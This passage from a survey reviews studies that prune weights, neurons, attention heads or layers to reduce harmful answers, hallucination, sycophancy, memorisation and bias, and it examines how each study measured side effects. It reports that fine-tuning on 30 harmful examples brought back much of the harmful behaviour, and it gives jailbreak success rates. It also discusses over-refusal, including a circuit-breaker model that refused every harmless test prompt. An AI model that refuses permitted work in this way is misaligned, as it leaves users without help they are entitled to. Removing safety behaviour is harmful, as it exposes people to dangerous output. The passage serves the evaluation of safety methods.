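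The side effects of pruning also depend on the examples used to choose the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, can make a model behave badly in general even if the dataset contains bad advice on only one subject. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues pruned weights before fine-tuning to prevent this spread, and in most cases scores on general benchmarks changed little. But when they chose the weights using advice on extreme sports, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored significantly lower on coding, which has no obvious link to sport.

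### The partial return of harmful answers

The pruned models still had the knowledge behind harmful answers, and much of the harmful behaviour came back when the researchers fine-tuned them on 30 harmful examples. The recovery was incomplete. A second model was used to rate how useful the answers would be to a malicious person. After the same fine-tuning, the unpruned models received a median score of 9 out of 10, and the pruned models scored lower. Some of the pruned models' answers were laid out like instructions but had no usable content. StrongREJECT scores often did not reflect this difference, so the choice of grader affected how complete the recovery looked.

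Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the effect of pruning. After training on general instructions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had a harmfulness score of 0.153 with pruning and 0.224 without. For Llama, the scores were 0.036 and 0.300. Developers routinely fine-tune open models, so a measurement taken right after pruning may not hold for the model people end up using.

Orgad and colleagues write that their results with B-TAP provide "insight rather than a deployable defense". They say practical use would require larger models, a remedy for the effects on neighbouring topics, and a way to combine pruning with existing safety training.

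### Removing thousands of times more weights

Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, do propose pruning as a practical fix. They removed 3% of a model's weights, which is at least 3,000 times the share that B-TAP removes. Their scoring needs no gradients, so it runs on modest hardware. For each weight they multiply its absolute size by the activity of its inputs while the model is writing a response, first for unsafe responses and then for safe ones, and take the ratio:

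$$I = \frac{|w| \cdot a_{\text{unsafe}}}{|w| \cdot a_{\text{safe}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $a$ is the input activity and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The weight's size appears in both the numerator and the denominator and nearly cancels, so the score mainly compares activity on two kinds of text. Pochinkov and Schoots made a similar comparison for neurons.

The method then adds up the highest scores in each weight matrix, prunes a tenth of the matrix with the highest total, and scores everything again. It repeats this until it has removed 3% of the model's weights. The greedy version follows a single path and took under eight minutes on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Beam search keeps up to five partly pruned versions at each step, choosing those that make unsafe text less likely while preserving safe text. It took about 41 minutes.

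Si and colleagues compared their method with three others: further training on preferred answers (DPO), fine-tuning that turns harmful output into noise (circuit breakers), and a long safety instruction in the prompt. For the utility score below, a separate language model graded the usefulness of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. The over-refusal test used harmless prompts that look suspicious.

| Mistral 7B | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal | Utility |
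| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| DPO | 17.0% | 23.7% | 7.95 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 100% | 8.16 |
| Safety instruction | 0% | 59.7% | 7.33 |
| Pruning 3% in one pass | 11.2% | 36.3% | 2.70 |
| Greedy pruning | 1.67% | 46.0% | 6.96 |
| Beam-search pruning | 1.17% | 46.0% | 7.13 |

Beam search nearly eliminated unsafe answers, but it doubled over-refusal and lowered utility by almost a full point. The abstract's description of this as "minimal utility loss" seems optimistic. Pruning the same share of weights in one pass, with the cuts spread evenly over the model, was disastrous. Beam search may have done better partly because it rescores after each cut, so it can respond to changes that scores from the intact model wouldn't reflect. But the one-pass version also spread its cuts differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of rescoring.

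The circuit-breaker model refused every harmless prompt in the over-refusal test but still had the highest utility score in the table, because none of the utility prompts looked suspicious. An average utility score can therefore hide over-refusal. If the researchers had reported only unsafe answers and utility, this model would have clearly ranked first.

Pruning for safety often increases over-refusal, but not always. In two larger Mistral models, over-refusal rose by about eight percentage points and utility fell by 0.8 and 1.1. In Google's Gemma 7B, over-refusal rose from 42.5% to 65.0%. In a version of Llama 3 whose safety training had broken down during fine-tuning, over-refusal fell from 43.0% to 24.3%, but utility also fell, from 8.61 to 7.13.

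Si and colleagues also tested four jailbreaks on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The jailbreaks succeeded in 46% to 54% of cases before pruning and in 1% to 22% afterwards. The researchers did not measure calibration or test whether fine-tuning would bring the unsafe answers back. They also did not report knowledge, mathematics and coding separately, so it is unclear which abilities account for the lost utility. Finally, they did not include a random-pruning control. It would have been more informative here than it was for B-TAP, because randomly removing 3% of the weights could well do noticeable harm, unlike randomly removing 0.001%.

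### Neurons that predict false answers

False answers are harder to specify as a target than harmful ones, because a model produces true and false statements in much the same way. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are more active when a model is making something up. For each model, they asked every trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong. They measured each feed-forward neuron's share of its block's output while the model was writing the answer itself. They then trained a simple classifier to predict false answers from these measurements, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. They called the neurons left with positive weights "H-neurons".

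In six models of 4 to 70 billion weights, these neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the total. The classifier told true trivia answers from false ones with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% with the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The researchers then multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made models more compliant. They were more likely to accept a false premise, repeat a misleading passage, abandon a correct answer when challenged, and obey a harmful instruction. Lower factors had the opposite effect.

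Gao and colleagues report no tests of general ability after suppressing the neurons, so it is unclear whether this apparent fix for several problems has side effects. They did consider that risk when deciding how many neurons to select, taking into account how well the model answered trivia questions with those neurons suppressed. They also conclude that simple suppression is insufficient, since a workable fix would have to keep the model helpful. On one of their measures, they count it as a success if the model stops following a misleading passage in the prompt. The same change could harm the model when it is asked to summarise a document, because it is then supposed to follow the passage.

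In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues repeated the search in Google's Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma, both with 4 billion weights, and measured accuracy directly (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*). The neurons they selected also predicted false answers, but the models answered slightly fewer questions correctly with those neurons switched off.

| Model and questions | Neurons removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random neurons |
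| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, trivia | 9 | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 7 | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.504 |

Both drops were small but statistically significant over five runs of 500 questions. On trivia, removing the selected neurons lowered the score by 2.4 points, and removing nine random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the selected neurons.

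The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the researchers measured different things. Gao and colleagues found that suppression makes a model less willing to go along with a prompt. Cavus and colleagues counted correct answers, and their scoring program marked refusals as wrong. If the neurons promote answering in general, suppressing them could turn some false answers and some correct answers into refusals. Replacing false answers with refusals would be an improvement, but it wouldn't raise accuracy, while losing correct answers would lower it. To tell whether the fix works, a tester would have to count correct answers, false answers and refusals separately, which neither group did.

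Gao and colleagues also selected more neurons in the same Gemma model, roughly 35 (about 0.01%) compared with nine for Cavus and colleagues. That may explain some of the difference in strength, but the selection is also unstable. Cavus and colleagues found 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and the activity of 19 of them closely tracked that of at least one unselected neuron. Repeating the search on resampled data gave sets of neurons that only partly overlapped, and no neuron appeared for all three sets of questions. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a classifier of this kind picks one more or less arbitrarily. Removing the neurons on one such list would therefore leave near-duplicates in place, and a second developer using the same method might remove different neurons and cause different side effects. Cavus and colleagues say the most important next step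 is to test general ability, which their study did not do.

### Removing memorised text

Language models can recite passages from their training data word for word, which creates privacy and copyright problems. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this ability in general, without listing the passages to forget. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction.

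A memorised passage depends on a precise setting of the weights, so the curvature is high for that passage. But each passage depends on a different direction. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Averaged over all the texts, the first has a curvature of 0.01 and the second has a curvature of 1. Directions with low average curvature are therefore good candidates for memorisation.

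Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens of training text. For each feed-forward weight matrix $W$, they found the main directions $v_j$ in which its inputs vary and the main directions $u_i$ in which the gradients at its output vary. Each direction has a strength, $\mu_j$ for inputs and $\lambda_i$ for gradients, and the product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ estimates the curvature of the pair. The edit keeps the pairs with the highest products until they account for a chosen fraction of the total, and deletes the rest:

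$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{kept}} \left(u_i^\top W v_j\right) u_i v_j^\top$$

If two gradient directions have strengths 10 and 1, and two input directions have the same strengths, the four products are 100, 10, 10 and 1. To keep 90% of the total of 121, the edit retains the 100 and one of the 10s. This removes the matrix's response to rarely used combinations and can change every weight in the matrix slightly, whereas B-TAP zeroes individual weights.

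In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights and public training data, the flat (low-curvature) directions did respond more to memorised text. At the input to the feed-forward block in layer 22, the half with the lowest curvature was 23.1% more active on memorised passages than on other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature was 26% more active on the other text. Deleting flat directions suppressed recitation of test passages about as well as BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that needs examples of what to forget. Compared with BalancedSubnet, it also suppressed far more memorised text that neither method had targeted, and left the model better at predicting ordinary text.

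The edit was cleaner than its competitor by that last measure, yet it consistently damaged arithmetic and the recall of facts. The model still answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer, and its logical reasoning was preserved or, in some cases, improved. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialised directions that few other tasks use. These directions have little weight in an average over ordinary text, so an edit that deletes whatever has low weight in that average will tend to delete them. In support of this, performance fell more on tasks that activated the deleted directions more strongly.

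The arithmetic result is more worrying for developers, because someone who removes memorised text might think to check whether the model can still recall facts but has less reason to suspect that it can no longer add.

### What each study counted as a side effect

The five groups would not agree on what a clean removal is, because they checked for different kinds of damage.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Where they looked for damage | What they compared it with |
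| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Orgad and colleagues | 0.0005% to 0.001% of weights | 17 benchmarks, harmless financial questions, refusing, explaining and detecting harm | Matched random weights and next-ranked weights |
| Si and colleagues | 3% of weights | One utility score and over-refusal | One-pass pruning and three other kinds of fix |
| Gao and colleagues | Up to 0.035% of neurons | Trivia accuracy, while selecting neurons | Random neurons, for prediction only |
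| Cavus and colleagues | 7 or 9 neurons | Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind | Random neurons in the same layers |
| Merullo and colleagues | Low-curvature directions in feed-forward matrices | Prediction of ordinary text, arithmetic, factual recall, logical reasoning | An earlier method for removing memorised text |

The worst damage tended to appear where researchers had a specific reason to look. Orgad and colleagues wrote their financial questions because they suspected that pruning would affect other topics that models learn to refuse. On those questions, Llama's refusals rose thirtyfold, a change that the 17 standard benchmarks had shown only as a lower score for following instructions. Merullo and colleagues found the loss in arithmetic because they asked how closely different tasks resemble memorisation. A single average over general tests would have missed both problems.

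The groups also differed in what they counted as a target and what they counted as a side effect. Si and colleagues wanted the model to refuse more harmful requests and considered more refusals of harmless ones a side effect, so they measured both. Gao and colleagues treated all four kinds of compliance as parts of one fault, so their results had no category for compliance that a user would want.

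## Experiments that switch off attention heads

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, so they are a reasonable place to look for the cause when a model relies on the wrong information, such as a user's mistaken opinion or a false premise in a question. They are also few enough to test. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 1 to 14 billion weights and between 512 and 1,920 heads each.

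### How researchers choose and silence heads

One way to choose heads is patching. The experimenter runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a head's output from the first run into the second, and measures how far the answer moves. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, used patching to study sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user against the evidence. They asked multiple-choice questions plainly, then again with a wrong opinion in the prompt, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". If $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, a head's effect is

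$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{misled}}}{m_{\text{plain}} - m_{\text{misled}}}$$

Suppose the margin is 3 without the opinion, −2 with it, and −1 after the experimenter patches one head. Patching that head alone undoes 1 point of the 5-point shift, so the effect is 1/5.

Heads that look up the answer also score highly on this measure, and removing them would damage ordinary answering. To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues made a third version of each question, which had no opinion but swapped the letters of the right answer and a wrong one. In Llama 3.1 8B, heads after layer 16 that mattered for the opinion also tended to matter for the swap (correlation 0.85). The correlation was weak among earlier heads (0.26), and the researchers called the strongest of these "opinion heads".

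They then checked this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a head's output. The probes could read the user's suggested answer from the opinion heads' outputs, but did not find a strong signal for the correct answer. A probe shows only that information is present, so it is weaker evidence than patching that the model uses that information.

Other researchers search for heads by removing them and watching a score. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, removed one head at a time. Bair and colleagues removed random groups of heads and fitted a regression:

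$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_j \phi_j x_j + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the model's score, $\phi_j$ is 1 if head *j* is off and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the estimated effect of removing it. The regression pushes most effects to zero, which assumes that only a few heads matter for any one task. To find five heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, a search that removes one head at a time and tests every head again after each choice needs 5,120 evaluations. The regression needed 100. Removing the five heads it found lowered a mathematics score by 48.4 points, compared with 55.4 for the five found by the slower search. The regression treats interactions between heads as noise, though self-repair can make them large.

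Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, tried to account for interactions between heads. Testing one combination of removed heads on a 7-billion-weight model took about 13 minutes, so they trained two small networks to predict the results from the list of removed heads. This let them estimate the results of almost 3,000 combinations a second. Collecting the training data and training the networks took about 1,900 GPU hours.

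Most of these researchers replace the chosen heads' outputs with zeros. In Bair and colleagues' tests, replacing them with their means did nearly as much damage to the targeted skill. Chen and colleagues point out that zeroing, unlike patching, also removes whatever a head contributes on both prompts. A head can therefore look like an ideal target under patching and still cause side effects when a developer removes it.

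### Hallucination in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and they sometimes describe things that are not there. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied questions with a false premise, such as one about an object missing from the image. In five open models of 7 to 8 billion weights, they replaced each head's output with its output from a neutral question about the same image. They found that some heads, which they called driving heads, pushed the model towards the false premise, while others, called resisting heads, pushed it back towards the image.

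The next experiment zeroed the heads and tested the models on 500 new questions. All five models hallucinated less without the driving heads and more without the resisting heads. Removing equal numbers of both gave rates in between, often close to the original rate or above it. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads, averaged over five draws, left the rate near the original, so the benefit came from the choice of heads. The resisting effect was concentrated in relatively few heads, so a developer who removed some of them for an unrelated reason could make the model more likely to accept false premises.

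Jiang and colleagues also built a conditional version of the fix. A probe reads the resisting heads, and the software zeroes the driving heads only when the probe detects a conflict between the question and the image. The table gives the share of answers that followed a false premise about an object, and the accuracy on matching questions without a false premise. All figures except the number of heads are percentages.

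| Model | Driving heads removed | Hallucination, unedited | Heads always off | Heads off on detection | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy with detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 30 | 28.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 30 | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 74.7 | 74.6 |
| InternVL3 8B | 47 | 69.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 50 | 44.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
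| LLaVA 7B | 64 | 86.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 63.4 | 56.9 |

With the detector, the intervention kept most of its benefit. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by less than two points in three models, but by 4.7 in InternVL3 and 6.5 in LLaVA. The researchers suggest that the detector may have fired on ordinary questions, or that the driving heads in these two models also help answer them. They do not report accuracy for the intervention without the detector, so it is unclear how much accuracy loss the detector prevented.

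The measured side effects also depended on the grader. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, graded the answers for the table. When Llama 3.3 70B graded them instead, LLaVA lost only 1.5 points of accuracy, while Qwen3-VL lost 2.2 instead of 0.1. Both graders counted an answer as a hallucination only if it followed the false premise, so answers that were vague or wrong in some other way counted as successes. That may be why the average answer-quality rating fell slightly for four of the five models and did not rise for the fifth, even though all five hallucinated less.

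A model can avoid errors by being vague or by saying less. In *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had LLaVA-7B describe photographs while they muted 15% of the heads in every layer. Muting the heads that attended most to the image roughly doubled hallucination. Muting the heads that attended least to it reduced hallucination significantly, but also made the descriptions shorter and lowered their F1 score.

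The F1 score combines precision, the share of the objects mentioned that are really in the image, with recall, the share of the objects in the image that the model mentions. An invented example shows how a model can hallucinate less and still get a worse F1 score. Suppose a photograph contains 12 objects:

| | Objects mentioned | Really there | Share hallucinated | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
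| Before removal | 10 | 8 | 20% | 67% | 0.73 |
| After removal | 4 | 4 | 0% | 33% | 0.50 |

Removing the heads has eliminated two false statements and four true ones. Someone who checks photographs for evidence might accept that trade-off, but a blind user who wants to know what is in a room might not. A developer could also get shorter descriptions from the original model by asking for them, so a fair test would compare the edited model with the original writing at the same length. If the original hallucinated just as rarely, removing the heads would only have made the descriptions shorter.

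Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to muting heads in every layer, including layers where even the lowest-ranked heads work well. When they ranked all the heads together, the 50 worst clustered in certain layers. Their own method leaves the heads in place and, in layers where attention to the image looks too diffuse, mixes the attention pattern of the most image-focused head into the weaker ones.

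### Sycophancy

Chen and colleagues tested whether removing opinion heads would stop a model from agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. They used science, medicine and engineering questions that the model answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer. So before any heads were removed, the model scored 100% on the plain versions and 0% on the misleading versions.

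In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing a single opinion head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when questions came with a misleading opinion, and lowered accuracy on plain questions by at most 6 points. Zeroing a small set of these heads removed most of the sycophancy, and accuracy on plain questions still fell little. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads, and zeroing a single head helped less.

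Whether removing the heads is worthwhile depends on how often users suggest wrong answers. Suppose a removal gains 44 points on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer and loses 6 points on the rest. If $p$ is the share of questions with a wrong suggestion, the removal breaks even when $44p = 6(1-p)$, or at $p = 12\%$. The last column of the table gives this break-even share for each model.

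| Model | Largest gain under misleading opinions | Largest loss on plain questions | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 points | 6 points | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.8 points | 5.3 points | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.0 points | 4.9 points | 23% |

This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, because the largest gain and the largest loss may come from different heads. It also applies only to questions where the model is easy to sway. Even so, the removal could lower overall accuracy for users who mostly ask plain questions.

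The choice of questions is another problem, because accuracy under misleading opinions started at 0% and could only rise, while plain accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Almost any disturbance might cause a little of both, so a random control would be especially useful here. The researchers report none for these removals.

The experiments also did not include users who are right. The opinion heads seem to carry whatever answer the user states, so removing them might also make a model ignore a correct suggestion on a question it would get wrong without help. A test with only misleading opinions would count ignoring the user's opinion as an improvement.

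The opinion heads seem to handle stated opinions in general. Chen and colleagues repeated the patching with free-form trivia questions, with opinions stated in a second turn, and with opinions that described the answer without naming it. Each time, eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before. But when the user only expressed doubt, for example by asking "Are you sure?", just four of the ten were the same. Some of the heads that made the model back down under doubt helped it keep its correct answer when the user stated an opinion. Removing them might therefore make the model more likely to accept a stated wrong answer.

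### Social bias

Zayed and colleagues defined bias by how toxic a model's text becomes when the prompt mentions different groups. If $T_g$ is the average toxicity for group *g* and $\bar{T}$ is the average over all groups, then

$$\text{bias} = \sum_g \left|\bar{T} - T_g\right|$$

"Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers" measured how much removing each head changed gender bias and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. In most models, the method protected the 30% of heads that mattered most for perplexity, then removed the remaining heads that added most to bias. Gender bias fell by between 8% (in Llama 2) and 39.5% (in a small GPT-Neo model).

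Two years later, Dasu and colleagues used the same measures to test Attention Pruning, their method of searching for combinations of heads to switch off. Bias fell by 41% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, while perplexity rose from 11.7 to 13.2. In Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, bias fell by 21% and perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.2. Attention Pruning beat the earlier method on both measures in four of the six models.

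Their results for the small GPT-Neo model also show how easily a broken model can do well on this measure of bias:

| GPT-Neo, 125 million weights | Bias | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 0.399 | 35.6 |
| Attention Pruning | 0.241 | 41.9 |
| Fairness-aware pruning (2023 method) | 0.221 | 47.2 |
| Pruning the heads with the smallest weights | 0.193 | 5.2 million |
| Best result from random pruning | 0.168 | 54 million |

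The two least biased models in the table are useless. As Dasu and colleagues note, meaningless text has little bias because it is about equally toxic whichever group the prompt mentions. Perplexity detects damage this severe, but it was the only measure of usefulness in either study. Neither team tested whether the pruned models had lost a particular skill.

Both teams checked whether pruning for gender bias made other biases worse. Dasu and colleagues found that bias by race, nationality, sexual orientation and age fell in all six models. Zayed and colleagues also found reductions in most cases, although bias by religion rose slightly in one model. These results are limited evidence that the fix generalises, because only the demographic group in the prompt changed, while the task and the measure stayed the same. A removal that made all the text less toxic would also shrink every gap.

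In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) varied the situation instead. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct what opening offer to make to a seller, changing the product and the seller's name. The model suggested lower offers to sellers whose names people associate with Black Americans. The gap averaged 0.59 standard deviations across ten products, which the researchers had picked from a list of 30 because these products showed the largest gaps.

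The researchers chose which heads to remove by measuring how much attention each head gave to the name. They took the top 40 heads for Black-associated names, excluding any in the top five for white-associated names. They chose neurons in a similar way, then tested three sets of heads and three sets of neurons on the purchase questions. The first set came from the question being tested, the second from the other nine products, and the third from questions about services, leisure activities and household finance.

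| Source of the removed parts | Gap after removing heads | Gap after removing neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None removed | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same question | −0.17 | +0.07 |
| The other nine products | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Other kinds of question | −0.57 | −0.37 |

Removing heads reduced the gap by 71% when the researchers chose the heads using the same question they tested on, but by only 3% when they chose them using other kinds of question. Removing neurons eliminated nearly the whole gap in the first case and 37% of it in the second. The researchers conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context.

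The experiment probably overstates how specific the bias is. The second and third sets contained only the parts that all nine of their source questions had selected, so they were probably smaller than the first. Ma and colleagues note that the third set changed the model least. Some of the lost benefit may therefore come from removing fewer parts, and comparing sets of equal size would show how much. The figures for the first set may also be too favourable, because the researchers tested those parts on the question they had used to choose them.

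The check for side effects was also narrow. It measured how often the pruned models still answered with a price within the original model's range, which was at least 98% of the time. That rules out a collapse on these questions, but a model could pass this check and still have lost unrelated abilities.

Evidence from one context does not support a general claim that a fix has reduced bias. An auditor should therefore keep some whole contexts out of the selection of heads and test the fix on those. Holding back only a few products would have made this fix look far better than it was. Ma and colleagues also argue that the law should place some responsibility on deployers, the companies that put a model to a particular use, because developers cannot foresee every use. A deployer would then need to repeat the bias test on its own kind of question, even if the developer had published a good result.

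### Losing one skill while the average holds

Bair and colleagues removed attention heads to find where skills are located, but their results are also a warning about how testers look for side effects. They chose five heads in Llama 3.1 8B using GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. They then removed the heads one after another and compared the GSM8K score with the average score on four other tests.

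| Heads removed | GSM8K score | Change in the average of four other tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 78.5 | – |
| 1 | 50.4 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 47.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 44.7 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 38.9 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 30.1 | −1.1 |

Removing one head of 1,024 lowered the model's mathematics score by more than a third, while its average on the other tests stayed the same. Over three runs of the search, removing five heads lowered GSM8K by 40.6 points on average. In the control, removing five random heads lowered GSM8K by about 6 points, with a wide spread, and lowered each of the other tests by less than 3. The ability to solve problems in several steps may be unusually easy to damage.

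If a safety fix happened to remove these heads, a tester who used only the four other tests, which cover common sense, reading, science and general knowledge, would report almost no damage. Even adding GSM8K might not reveal the damage if the tester reported only an average, since a 48-point loss on one of 20 equally weighted tests lowers the average by just 2.4 points.

One of the skills Bair and colleagues removed was swearing, which some developers might want to remove as a safety fix. Removing five attention heads from Llama 3.1 8B cut swear words by about 80% and lowered the general average by only 0.5 points. But most of the 12 test prompts were reasonable requests, such as one for a list of words to filter from a website, so the drop in swearing would also count as a loss of useful help.

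The researchers set aside some of the heads their search found, which they call universal heads because they matter for many tasks at once. Including these heads would have made the general averages worse. Removing one from the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its mathematics score by 81 points, its code score by 63 and its general average by 38. When asked for various programs, the model kept writing the same function to check whether a number is prime. Yet its average score for swearing and rhyming hardly changed, so a narrow enough test can miss even damage this severe.

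Bair and colleagues suggest that larger models concentrate skills in fewer heads, but their mathematics results don't show a steady trend. Removing five heads lowered the mathematics score by 32 points in the Qwen model with 3 billion weights, by 61 points in the 7-billion model and by 23 points in the 14-billion model.

In the two smaller Llama models, some heads seem to matter more for the form of a question than for its subject. Removing a single head reduced MMLU scores to the level of random guessing, while the average of the other three general tests held up. Scores also fell to chance on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model may only have lost the ability to answer that kind of multiple-choice question, but a tester who saw only the WMDP result might conclude that the removal had erased dangerous knowledge.

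## Experiments that skip or remove whole layers

Removing a whole layer sometimes improves a model's behaviour, although it seems a crude way to change one behaviour, since each layer of Llama 3.1 8B contains 32 attention heads and a feed-forward block. When Li and colleagues skipped layers in the upper half of Llama 3 8B, some of the skips raised its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer by repeating common misconceptions. They concluded that false statements tend to arise in the deeper layers. Their layer-blending method, DeLask (Decoder Layer Skipping), weakens such layers instead of removing them.

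Other researchers have removed layers outright, usually to make a model smaller and faster. Their experiments did not target a particular behaviour, but they tested for many more side effects than Li and colleagues did.

### How DeLask chooses a layer

DeLask converts the stream after each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if the model ended there. Let $p_j$ be the probabilities after layer *j*. DeLask compares the change made by layer *j* with the change made by the layer before it:

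$$\Delta_j = p_j - p_{j-1}, \qquad c_j = \frac{\Delta_j \cdot \Delta_{j-1}}{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_{j-1} \rVert}$$

The value $c_j$ is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, so it is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Li and colleagues treat a clearly negative value as a sign of hallucination. They rely on a theoretical result that, under certain conditions, the layers of a transformer compute the same thing as successive steps of gradient descent, a procedure that gradually reduces an error. On that view, a layer that reverses the previous change is a step in the wrong direction.

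Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and only three answers have any probability (the numbers are invented):

| | After layer 20 | After layer 21 | After layer 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sydney | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Melbourne | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Layer 21 changes the probabilities by (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) and layer 22 changes them by (−0.2, 0.2, 0), so the cosine between the two changes is −0.94. At the best setting, DeLask acts whenever the cosine is below −0.15, so here it blends the stream after layer 22 with the stream after layer 21 in nearly equal parts. The two states differ only by what layer 22 added, so blending them roughly halves that layer's contribution, which should raise Canberra's probability.

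But if the user had asked which city hosted the 2000 Olympics, the same numbers would mean that layer 22 was correcting a mistake, and DeLask would weaken the correction. The cosine depends only on how the prediction changed, not on which answer is correct.

Reversals are also common in models that are working normally. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers partly undo each other in most model families, including Llama 3, most often at numbers, dates and punctuation. They suggest that one layer adds several possible readings of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For the last three digits of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might add the readings hundreds, thousands and millions. They did not test this explanation. They also measured what layers add to the residual stream, not how predictions change, so the reversals they counted may not be the ones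 DeLask detects. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, which overlaps with the range where DeLask operates.

A late reversal can also be useful. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) studied language models that judge whether news articles are fake. On unaltered articles, the models' confidence rose above their accuracy in the upper layers, and the final layers then brought it back down. A method that weakens reversals might leave some of that excess confidence in place. Li and colleagues had to make an exception for the final layer because skipping it did harm, even though its cosine was negative.

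### Small gains from partial skipping

The table gives DeLask's results on Llama 3 8B, in percent. The TruthfulQA score, MC1, is the share of questions on which the model assigns the true answer a higher probability than any false answer. ARC Challenge consists of science questions, and CoQA consists of conversations about a passage.

| Test | Unedited | DeLask from layer 16 | DeLask from layer 4 |
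| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 39.72 | 41.74 | – |
| MMLU | 65.25 | 65.43 | 60.17 |
| ARC Challenge | 53.33 | 54.10 | 46.84 |
| TriviaQA | 71.61 | 72.65 | 63.76 |
| GSM8K | 54.89 | 55.42 | 37.24 |
| CoQA | 67.40 | 68.05 | 62.89 |

If DeLask starts at layer 16 of 32, every score rises slightly. The gain on GSM8K is only about seven questions out of 1,319, so it is safest to conclude only that DeLask did no measurable harm to mathematics at this setting. If it starts at layer 4, the model loses almost a third of its GSM8K score. Starting later than layer 16 does much less damage than starting at layer 4, but with starts at layers 20 and 24, the model scores below the unedited model on at least one test. Layer 16 is the only starting layer the researchers tried that improved scores on all five general tests.

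The gain on TruthfulQA is also less reliable than it looks. Li and colleagues tried nine combinations of the cosine threshold and β, the setting that controls the blend, on TruthfulQA itself and reported the best one. The average MC1 across all nine was 40.7, a gain of about one point instead of two. On MC2, which measures the total probability the model gives to true answers, three of the nine combinations scored below the unedited model.

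Every value of β tested makes the blend almost exactly half and half. Changing β from 0.01 to 0.005 moves the proportions by about a tenth of a percentage point, yet MC1 fell from 41.74 to 40.37. If such a small change in the edit can lower the score by 1.4 points, a gain of 2 points needs repeated runs or a second set of questions to support it.

The paper also gives two different baseline MC1 scores for the unedited model, 39.72 in its main results and 27.72 in its comparison of settings. The higher figure is more plausible, since the four other decoding methods in the main results scored between 35 and 40. Even the worst setting would appear to gain 12 points against the lower figure.

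Li and colleagues don't report testing refusal, over-refusal or ECE. They also don't compare DeLask with a version that halves randomly chosen layers equally often, so their results cannot show how much the cosine test contributes.

### What full removal breaks

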